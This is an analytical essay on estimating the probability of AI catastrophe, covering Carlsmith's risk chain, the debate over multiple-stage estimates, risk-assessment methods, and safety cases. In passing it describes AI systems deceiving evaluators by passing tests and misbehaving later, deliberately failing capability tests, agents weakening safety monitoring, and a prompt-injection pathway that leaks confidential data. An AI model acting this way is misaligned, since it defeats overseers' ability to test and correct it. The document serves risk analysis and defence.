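A demonstration plant can produce failure data for a new reactor design, but nobody can run a trial AI catastrophe, and most of the probabilities people quote for one are direct guesses. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports several. AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei at 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome. AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks a nuclear holocaust is much more likely. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, said 10–20% but added that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

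A risk chain is an estimate of a catastrophe's probability written as the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the steps before it. It may be just as wrong as a single number given without a breakdown, but critics can see which step they disagree with.

### Six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asked how likely it is that humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

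Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would help them. He calls these APS systems, for advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. Power is useful for almost any objective, so he expects such systems to have a reason to seek it. If their objectives differ from what their makers intended, they may seek it in ways nobody intended, and he calls such systems misaligned.

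| Step by 2070, given the steps above it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
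| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the 65% for the first step on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion. He gave the second step 80% because planning and strategic awareness seemed useful for many tasks. Most of the other 20% reflected the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do the same work.

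He found the third step the hardest to judge. He thought it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets. Training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems. But a system might pretend to be better aligned than it is, and competing companies might use a system they had doubts about.

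If the third step is true, somebody will be tempted to use unsafe systems, so Carlsmith gave the fourth step, in which such systems cause $1 trillion of damage, a 65% chance. He expected smaller accidents to come first, and part of the remaining 35% was for the chance that people would respond to them properly. He put the fifth step lower because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the disempowerment of everyone. He wrote that he had not thought much about the sixth.

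Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to the 5.1% for disasters that did not fit his premises. In May 2022 he inserted a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, and *Shorter version of report on existential risk*, his post introducing a condensed edition, has the same figure. The note did not include new probabilities for the steps, but small changes to several of them could explain the increase. Raising each of the first five by about 15% of its value, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%, would double the product.

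### One path through an event tree

Carlsmith's chain has the same form as one accident sequence in an event tree. Each step is a branch point, and a "no" at any step leads to an ending without this catastrophe. His figures also imply probabilities for those endings. For example, there is about an 8% chance that misaligned systems cause more than $1 trillion of damage and humans then regain control, which is higher than the chance that the systems cause such damage and humans never regain control.

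Rasmussen's team calculated most of its branch probabilities with fault trees, but Carlsmith's chain has no such analysis beneath its branches. Carlsmith judged the 40% for the third step as a whole, without breaking the step into parts. Lewis and colleagues had accepted judgement in the reactor study partly because the engineers were familiar with the kind of step they were judging. Nobody has experience of the last two steps in Carlsmith's chain, so that reason for accepting judgement does not apply to them.

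Carlsmith reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. When he put low-end values into every step, then high-end ones, the product went from about 1% to about 40%. Randomly sampling each step's value from a range gave a narrower spread, but he noted that this missed some correlations. A reactor model misses a correlation in the same way when it draws separate failure rates for two identical valves.

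Vague wording in the steps is another source of error. An engineer can say exactly how many spray pumps must stop before the spray system has failed, but Carlsmith did not think his premises were precise enough for a prediction market. Two people who give different probabilities for "strong incentives" may be reading the phrase differently.

The chain is easy to update, though. Someone who now regards the first two steps as settled can set both to 1, and the other 2021 figures then give:

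0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%

The analysts who scored reactor precursors updated their trees in the same way. But the probabilities of the later steps were averages over all the ways the first two steps might happen. If powerful systems arrive early, there is less time to learn how to align them, so the probability of the third step should go up as well.

### Several routes to the same disaster

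*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, uses a fault tree instead. Its top event is a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The model has several routes to that event, while Carlsmith's has one.

The number of routes in a model changes which steps look important. In fault-tree terms, Carlsmith's six premises form a single cut set. Every step has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1, because making any one of them impossible, for example by removing the incentives to build APS systems, brings the calculated risk to zero. But a footnote in his report lists routes that bypass some of the steps. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, or release one by accident, and a system lacking some of the three APS properties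 might still seek power. If such routes add one percentage point (an invented figure) to the chain's five, removing the incentives leaves a sixth of the total risk.

For this reason Carlsmith called his product a lower bound. By the factor-of-two test that Lewis and colleagues used, the omission would be significant if the unlisted routes held at least half of the probability. Carlsmith addressed nearly the same question in his replies to a review by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. In those replies, printed with the review in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he said he did not think the missing scenarios came close to half.

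That answer covers only disasters in which AI systems seek power for themselves. The essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimated the risk if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI roughly as capable as people in all areas, exists by 2070. It put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 6% from losing control of AGI and about 12% from all AGI-related causes combined.

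*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing many routes to catastrophe can inflate the total estimate, because people are reluctant to give very small probabilities. If someone lists ten independent routes and gives each 5% because 1% sounds overconfident, the chance that at least one happens comes out at 40%. At 1% each, it would be just under 10%. Adding the ten 5% figures would give 50% rather than 40%, because the rare-event approximation that works for pumps is inaccurate at probabilities this large.

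Blocking one route to an AI disaster can also make another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting the most capable models to governments and trusted parties, which addresses some dangers but could increase the danger of too much power in too few hands. In the two-pump cooling system, a better tank valve could only help, but an analyst of AI policy would have to recalculate the whole tree for each proposed measure to see whether it makes another branch worse.

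### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of Soares's institute, thinks people should not multiply steps like this at all. His main example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, or about 2% for all six. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets implied 74%.

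Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy and described three errors behind it. People give a late stage its ordinary probability when they should imagine a world in which all the earlier stages have happened. They forget that an outcome may not need every stage on the list. And they prefer middling probabilities, so adding enough stages can make the answer as low as they like. He thought the first error was hard to avoid even for people who know about it, because imagining a surprise changes people's minds much less than living through it.

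Jeff Kaufman, one of the people he criticized, had used a long chain to estimate the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death can one day be revived. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more cases of people using the method, and how well it had worked, before anyone called it a fallacy. That request is reasonable, because one famous miss, picked out after the event, is little evidence about how chains usually perform. The product rule is also a theorem, so a wrong answer must come from wrong inputs or missing routes, as in the example of the power supply and the cooling system that depends on it.

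Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith, arguing that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2^n, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He found it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% lay between the two. His own quick figures for a three-step version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to a 77% chance of catastrophe. When he went through all six steps he got 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he had made the same mistake.

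Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a three-step version, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. This is a weak safeguard, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent between versions. His better argument is that some claims do require many things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then getting hit by lightning while a shark eats you. In the discussion under his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that not splitting a claim into steps can hide how much it requires.

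In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment ran a larger test with a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. They estimated the probability of each of the six premises, and the table compares their medians with the other two sets of figures. Soares was considering a somewhat broader class of dangerous systems.

| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Soares |
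|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| Nearly everyone disempowered | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 69% |

The superforecasters also estimated the probability of the whole argument directly, and their answer was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. Yudkowsky would predict such a gap, but part of it may arise because the product of the medians can be lower than the median of the forecasters' own products, even when nobody makes a mistake about conditional probability. Suppose that three forecasters judge two steps, and their pairs of answers are 0.1 and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.9 and 0.1. The median for each step is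 0.1, so the medians multiply to 0.01. The forecasters' own products are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.09, with a median of 0.09.

The breakdown is more useful than any of the three totals. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three steps and much lower ones to the rest. The widest disagreement is over whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into the loss of everything, which the superforecasters put at 5%, Carlsmith at 40% and Soares at 95%. Carlsmith expects serious accidents to provoke a strong reaction, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did. Soares cites COVID-19, which he describes as a $10 trillion warning that did little to make the world take biological risks seriously.

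Soares also doubts that the warnings will come. He thinks an AI system able to do $1 trillion of damage could probably do far worse, so few systems would cause only that much. Carlsmith was somewhat sympathetic to this argument and was considering raising his figure for the fifth step. Some of the 1978 reviewers were reassured by the lack of near misses at reactors. If Soares is right, a similar record would be much less reassuring for AI.

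Soares's deeper complaint is about which side of the argument must meet a list of conditions. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he wrote that most possible outcomes are disasters and that survival is the narrow path, and he put the chance of ruin above 90%. Similarly, Eli Lifland, another of the report's reviewers, argued in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the report should have asked how likely humanity is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, because asking only how humanity might avoid a catastrophe makes the risk look smaller.

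Soares illustrated survival as a chain by supposing that it requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Someone might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

Carlsmith answered that the result depends on a step missing from the list, namely whether survival really requires all three. If humanity would still have a 30% chance when at least one condition fails (an invented figure), the total becomes:

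0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3 ≈ 46%

The same criticism applies to his own chain, since either side can make an outcome look unlikely by treating every helpful condition as necessary.

### One cause behind several failures

Yudkowsky's first error is the same one that common-cause failures expose in reactor models. Suppose that three safeguards stand between a misaligned AI system and a catastrophe, for example training, testing and monitoring. Analysts do not know whether such systems are hard or easy to control, and they give the hard world a probability of 0.4. In the hard world each safeguard fails with probability 0.8, and in the easy world with probability 0.2. Within either world the three fail independently. (All these numbers are invented.)

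The average failure probability of each safeguard is:

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

Multiplying three averages gives 0.44³ ≈ 0.085. The true probability that all three fail is the average over the two worlds:

0.4 × 0.8³ + 0.6 × 0.2³ = 0.2048 + 0.0048 ≈ 0.21

The naive answer is about two and a half times too low. To get the right one by multiplying steps, the analysts have to change their minds about the world after each failure:

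| Safeguard | Chance that the world is the hard one | Chance that the safeguard fails |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Second, after the first has failed | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Third, after both have failed | 0.91 | 0.75 |

The probabilities of these steps multiply to 0.21, as they should. When each step is correctly conditioned on the earlier ones, the later probabilities rise well above 0.5, and a cautious forecaster hesitates to write down numbers that high.

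Adding safeguards makes the naive answer worse. With six of them, multiplying the averages gives about 0.7%, while the true figure is about 10%.

The safeguards in this example are dependent only because the analysts do not know which world they are in. If they knew, they could treat the safeguards as independent. A beta-factor model, by contrast, represents dependence caused by shared physical shocks.

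Carlsmith recommends essentially this remedy in his reply to Soares. He thinks that when one underlying factor drives several steps, a good argument should make that factor a separate premise. Here the first branch would be "hard or easy", and the calculation would show that 98% of the risk comes from the hard world. A safeguard that works well only in the easy world would therefore barely reduce the total risk.

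The shared factor in the real case is less clear. Carlsmith suggested very fast AI progress, general incompetence in society's response, or the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about the whole subject. He also pointed out that the difficulty of alignment has little to do with when powerful AI arrives or how well governments react. Dependence can also make a second failure less likely, if the failure of one safeguard alarms people enough to strengthen the next. Averages would then overstate the risk.

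There is direct evidence that an AI model can share weaknesses with the model it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers to a question with four options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

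Both results make independence a poor starting assumption, although they come from ordinary test questions and don't measure how often two monitors would miss the same dangerous action. If each of two monitors misses 10% of such actions, independence implies that both miss the same 1%. If the second monitor misses half of what the first one misses, both miss 5%, and a third monitor trained in much the same way may add little. Whether the monitored system can interfere with the monitor may also matter. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission.

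### Failures that are chosen

Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of its estimates. This was sensible in one respect, because the method treats failures as events that happen with some frequency, whereas a saboteur can adapt. If engineers improve the valves, a saboteur may well attack a pump instead, even though the pump is no more likely to fail on its own.

Suppose that an attacker has three ways into a plant. The defences fail against 5% of attempts by the first route, 5% by the second and 20% by the third. In the past, 80% of attempts used the first route and 10% used each of the others. An event tree based on these figures gives an attempt a 6.5% chance of success. If the owner then cuts the first route's failure rate to 0.5%, the calculated chance falls to 2.9%. But an attacker who knows the defences would use the third route both before and after the improvement, so that attacker's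 chance of success would stay at 20%.

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security made this kind of calculation for bioterrorism, using an event tree in which terrorists' decisions, such as which disease to use, were branches with probabilities. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a committee of the US National Research Council objected that terrorists watch what defenders do and choose accordingly. It wanted the department to model them as intelligent adversaries pursuing their own aims. A probability for such a choice is valid only while the defences stay the same, but the department made the estimate to decide how to change them.

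Carlsmith himself makes the comparison with reactors, noting that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. The kind of misaligned system he describes would work against the people trying to contain it, perhaps with more skill than they have.

The evidence that engineers rely on most is a record of trials without failure. If a part fails at random, 300 such trials are strong evidence that its failure rate is below 1%, and the early reactor record gave the same kind of evidence. But a system that can recognise a test, and misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it, would certainly pass all 300 trials. A well-aligned system would too, so the clean record doesn't help tell them apart. Carlsmith thinks a system might also behave well for years after release, until open power-seeking was worth the risk.

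How far this applies is disputed. Carlsmith regards such deception as a fairly specific behaviour, because the system must care about what happens after the test, gain enough from being released, and escape detection by people looking for exactly this. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Many AI failures will be plain mistakes, and for those a failure rate makes sense.

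For the others, an analyst can ignore the probability of each choice and assume the worst one. Rasmussen's team did something similar with the location of pipe breaks. With the three routes, this means using 20% and ignoring past attempts, so the owner knows at once to look at the third route. The result is an upper bound for attacks by the listed routes, but it doesn't cover any route the analyst has missed.

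## Risk assessment methods adapted for AI systems

Assuming the worst on every listed route does not account for routes missing from the list. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment tried to make the list more complete by giving assessors a catalogue of hazards to work through. Their method builds on PRA as nuclear and aerospace engineers use it.

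The team could not copy the method directly. Nuclear analysts divide a plant into pumps, valves and cables with measurable failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network that way, and its behaviour can change whenever its developers train it further. The team also chose broad coverage over detailed analysis of a few threats, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

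### A catalogue of hazards

The catalogue has four main categories:

- **Capabilities:** what the system can do, such as planning.
- **Domain knowledge:** what it knows about risky subjects, such as biology or computer security.
- **Affordances:** the tools, access and surroundings it has, such as an internet connection.
- **Impact domains:** where harm would occur, such as people's health or the power grid.

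Each category branches through four further levels, down to individual hazards. The team aimed for full coverage only at the upper levels. The individual hazards are examples, and assessors have to add others that apply to the system they are evaluating.

Assessors take the catalogue one entry at a time, imagine that entry at its highest plausible level with everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider both the system's strengths and its weaknesses, because a system that plans well but overlooks side effects can competently carry out an unsafe plan. They then look at pairs of entries. Twenty entries make 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three, so for larger groups the team recommends relying on known or imagined threats.

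A catalogue like this makes it harder to overlook a whole class of hazard. It helps less with hazards that assessors know about but dismiss, as the analysts at Fukushima did with the tsunami.

### Pathways in both directions

Assessors next trace how a hazard could lead to harm. They use event trees to work forwards from the system's abilities, and fault trees to work backwards from possible harms.

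Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an assistant that answers questions from a store of documents. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions in the store. The assistant later retrieves it while handling a routine question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider. An assessor working backwards from the leak would find that the assistant must be able to both take in outside documents and send data out. An AND gate joins these two conditions, so removing either one blocks this pathway.

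The pathways continue into society, a stage where reactor analysts mostly had to model only weather, evacuation and radiation damage. For this stage, the team lists ways harm can spread or grow. If many hospitals use similar diagnostic systems, for example, the same bias can affect the same kinds of patients everywhere, and doctors may come to rely on the systems. This is a common-cause failure across hospitals, which an assessment of one hospital would miss.

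### Bands and a report card

Assessors place each pathway in a severity band and a likelihood band. The severity bands have concrete reference points, such as deaths or economic damage, and the likelihood bands are ranges of odds. The team thinks a point value for an unprecedented event would imply false precision.

In their review of earlier work, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the formula the team suggests for likelihood:

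P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

This is a risk chain of the same kind as Carlsmith's. The bands show how uncertain each step is, but the uncertainty compounds when the probabilities are multiplied. If each of the three probabilities is between 1% and 10%, their product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in 1,000, a thousandfold range compared with a tenfold range for each step.

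A workbook combines the estimates into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues think a single figure for a whole AI system would hide the differences between its risks, so assessors can group pathways by type of harm, such as failures of critical infrastructure. For each pathway, assessors also record the evidence, the assumptions, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. Lewis and colleagues had called the Reactor Safety Study inscrutable because it lacked such a record.

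Assessors who disagree compare their reasoning and revise their estimates. But the estimates still depend largely on judgement, and two companies' report cards are comparable only if both teams put similar hazards into similar bands.

### Six steps from a test score to a dollar figure

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, made the opposite choice and modelled a few scenarios in detail. Its forum post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* presents the work as a first attempt in the spirit of the Reactor Safety Study. AI companies mostly measure what their systems can do and add safeguards when a system passes some threshold. SaferAI wanted to estimate the harm itself, which it considers the only way to tell whether the safeguards are sufficient. Murray and colleagues describe six steps:

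1. Choose scenarios that represent a large part of the risk.
2. Break each scenario into factors that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate the factors for attackers who do not use AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of an AI system's abilities, such as its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system with given scores.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

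The first application was to cyberattacks, in Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave hundreds of possibilities, which the team cut to nine scenarios. They range from an amateur who diverts a company's payments to a government that steals weapons designs. Each scenario has four factors:

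expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 30%, the total becomes 1.3⁴ = 2.86 times as large, or about $29 million, although none of the four increases looks alarming on its own.

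The team broke the probability of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics attackers use. They included only steps whose failure would stop the attack. An attack is then like an accident sequence in an event tree, with the difference that the attacker needs every step to work:

P(success) = P(step 1 | B) × P(step 2 | step 1, B) × P(step 3 | step 2, B) × …

Here B is the AI system's benchmark score.

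The figures for attackers without AI came mainly from incident reports and past cases, and an outside expert checked each scenario. To test these checks, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

### Mapping scores to probabilities

The team used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 exercises from security competitions, and BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose about five from each benchmark. It then asked experts how likely a given kind of attacker is to complete a given step if a particular task is the hardest an AI system can solve.

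The experts' answers produce a curve from scores to probabilities. Suppose they estimate the probability of a step at 0.30 without AI, 0.40 with a system that can solve the third task and 0.60 with one that can solve the fifth. Interpolation would then give about 0.50 for a system that stops at the fourth task. The curve also covers systems that do not exist yet, which is useful for planning, but nobody can check that part.

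An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), applied the idea to a single factor and cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of expert panels as a precedent. Estimating a whole scenario takes far more work. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert gives 50 sets of estimates twice, with a discussion in between. The team approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Estimating this scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

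For the other eight scenarios, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented security experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. On the ransomware scenario, where the team had both sets of estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of how much AI raised the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

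### Beta distributions and simulation

Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The team fitted a beta distribution to each probability. Beta distributions cover only values between 0 and 1, and two parameters, α and β, set their shape. The mean is α / (α + β), so α = 3 and β = 7 give a mean of 0.3.

Rasmussen's lognormal distributions would not work for the steps of an attack, which often succeed. A lognormal distribution with a median of 0.3 and an error factor of 10 has a 95th percentile of 3, which is impossible for a probability. This problem hardly mattered for pumps that fail once in 1,000 demands.

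For quantities without an upper limit, the team used a stretched beta distribution called PERT, which depends on a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The team combined the factors with a Monte Carlo simulation, as Rasmussen's team had. In each round the simulation takes all its values from one expert, because someone who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about the next. Suppose one expert gives two steps a probability of 0.1 each and another gives both 0.5. Averaging the experts' values first gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Multiplying each expert's own values first gives 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13.

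### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage. The increase was largest for the amateur fraudster, since AI already helped with personalised emails and research on victims. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical system that can solve all the benchmark tasks. None of the four factors was the main cause across all scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

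The two decreases were for ransomware attacks on large companies and for state espionage. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time could hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues found that the decreases also came partly from a change in the shape of the ranges. The ranges for attackers without AI often had a long upper tail, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrow, symmetrical ones. For example, a quantity with a lowest value of 10, a most likely value of 50 and a highest value of 300 has a PERT mean of 85. If those values become 40, 50 and 60, the mean is 50. The estimated risk falls by 41% although the most likely value has not changed, so the decreases are weak evidence that AI hindered anyone.

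The team warns against using the exact figures for decisions and considers the models better suited to comparisons, such as comparing steps to find bottlenecks, where attackers most often fail. Every step in a single chain has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1, so that measure cannot rank them. SaferAI instead compared the logarithms of the steps' success probabilities. If three steps succeed with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, they account for 67%, 29% and 4% of the attacker's difficulty by this measure.

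In the ransomware scenario, attackers without AI had more trouble gaining higher access rights than spreading to other machines. With the AI of late 2025, spreading became the harder step. Defenders could use this finding even if the total risk estimate were wrong by a large factor, much as American regulators acted on the check valves.

### Asking for the answer directly

In the comments on SaferAI's post, a reader addressed in the replies as Fabien doubted that multiplying the model's factors improves on asking security experts directly how much damage a given AI system will cause. He thought modelling contributes much more to the estimate in the nuclear case. In cyberattacks, the factors affect one another. If attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them, and if losses grow, companies will spend more on defence. SaferAI's models leave out both effects, but an expert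 estimating the total damage can allow for them.

SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and interpret them more consistently, and that a single total would not show where the risk comes from. Fabien answered that if experts agree on the narrow facts but disagree on the total, they must disagree about the model, and using the organisers' model hides that disagreement. SaferAI conceded that it did not know whether the benefit of narrow questions remains once the answers are combined, and said it would like to try both methods and compare them.

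The superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises also estimated the overall risk directly, and their answer was five times the product of their medians for the premises. Neither case settles whether direct or multiplied estimates are more accurate. SaferAI's better argument is practical, since a defender deciding what to fix needs the breakdown by step.

### Networks instead of chains

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the thresholds at which a government or company should act, for example by pausing a release. It uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it. Each variable has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks for its scenarios, but these are mostly chains of attack steps, with the benchmark scores as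 shared causes. The networks in *Toward Risk Thresholds* represent the wider system, including defences, and leave out the details of particular attacks.

A network allows analysts to revise everything connected to a new piece of evidence. Suppose they give a 0.3 probability that an AI system could seriously help attackers. A capable system passes a certain test with probability 0.9, and any other system with probability 0.2 (all invented figures). After a pass, the probability of a dangerous capability rises to:

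(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.66

After a fail it drops to 0.05. Every attack step that depends on the capability changes as well.

If a capable system deliberately failed half the tests it could pass, its chance of passing would be 0.45. The probability of a dangerous capability after a fail would then be 0.23, more than four times higher than without deliberate failure. Murray and colleagues point out that tests which understate what AI systems can do would lower the estimates in all their models. They expect the probability of such understatement to outweigh every other factor once analysts include it.

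The number of probabilities a Bayesian network needs grows quickly as a variable gains causes. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

### What 22 experts found missing

Several of the people who built these methods, including Murray and Wisakanto, later co-wrote a paper on their shortcomings. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts.

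They report that most current models assume independent parameters and that this assumption is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. But a model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 correlations to estimate, which is 10 for five parameters and 45 for ten. Nobody has the data to estimate 45 correlations, and bad estimates could do more harm than leaving the correlations out.

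Treating correlated risk factors as independent can greatly understate the expected damage. Suppose AI is equally likely to leave all four of SaferAI's factors unchanged or to triple all of them. Each factor doubles on average, so an estimate that treats them as independent multiplies the damage by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. But the factors change together, so the damage either stays the same or is multiplied by 81, for an average of 41. This is a reason to prefer models with few parameters and an explicit common cause.

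The participants also thought that many of the methods in effect give lower bounds on risk, because the chosen scenarios cover only part of it. Such results can still help people compare remedies, but they cannot show that a system is safe enough. They may not even be lower bounds, since models that ignore improvements in defence may well overestimate the risk from the scenarios they include.

The most serious gap is validation. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but no AI catastrophe has happened, and records of near misses are poor. Nuclear regulators had 19,400 plant reports to search for precursors. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead. Researchers can give novices a task with and without an AI system and compare the measured difference with the model's estimate. SaferAI hopes to publish its predictions before such trials. One of its models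 also makes a testable prediction, which most estimates of AI risk do not. It implies that ransomware attacks will rise enough for security companies to notice once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench.

Participants also favoured several models over one, as in climate science. If models with different assumptions rank the remedies in the same order, the ranking deserves more trust even if the totals differ. But the models would have to be really different, because if they all depend on the same benchmarks, or on AI models that imitate experts, they can all be wrong for the same reason.

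### Safety cases

Some AI companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Supporters can argue that no list of everything an AI system might do wrong will ever be complete. A developer does not need such a list if they can show that the system lacks a dangerous ability or that a safeguard blocks it.

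This argument works well where the evidence is strong, because one solid barrier can protect against causes nobody has thought of. But it fails if any necessary claim in it is false. With ten independent claims, each 95% certain, the probability that all of them hold is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). For 95% overall, each claim would have to be about 99.5% certain. Wisakanto and colleagues add that developers may define the system's use too narrowly, so that the argument leaves out the largest risks.

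Risk models share the first weakness, as Murray and colleagues admit, and they can also leave risks out. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends using risk models and safety cases together, with the risk model as evidence inside the safety case. An argument that a system is safe enough needs some estimate of what could go wrong and how often, but a regulator cannot learn from the estimate alone why the remaining risk is acceptable.

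### Accidents without a broken part

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, who developed systems-theoretic analysis, raises a more basic objection. She argues that many accidents in complex systems happen even when every part works as designed, because the parts or the people in charge interact badly. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), therefore starts with how the system is controlled. Analysts list the commands that people or software can give, and ask when it would be dangerous to give each one, fail to give it, give it at the wrong time or stop it too soon.

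Three Mile Island, where misleading instruments led the operators to turn down working emergency cooling, is a strong example for Nancy Leveson's view that accidents are better analyzed as failures of control than as chains of component failures. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), also suits AI agents because it doesn't require a failure rate for the neural network. If an agent can delete files, an analyst would ask when deletion is dangerous, what the agent would have to misunderstand to delete them at that point, and who would notice in time.

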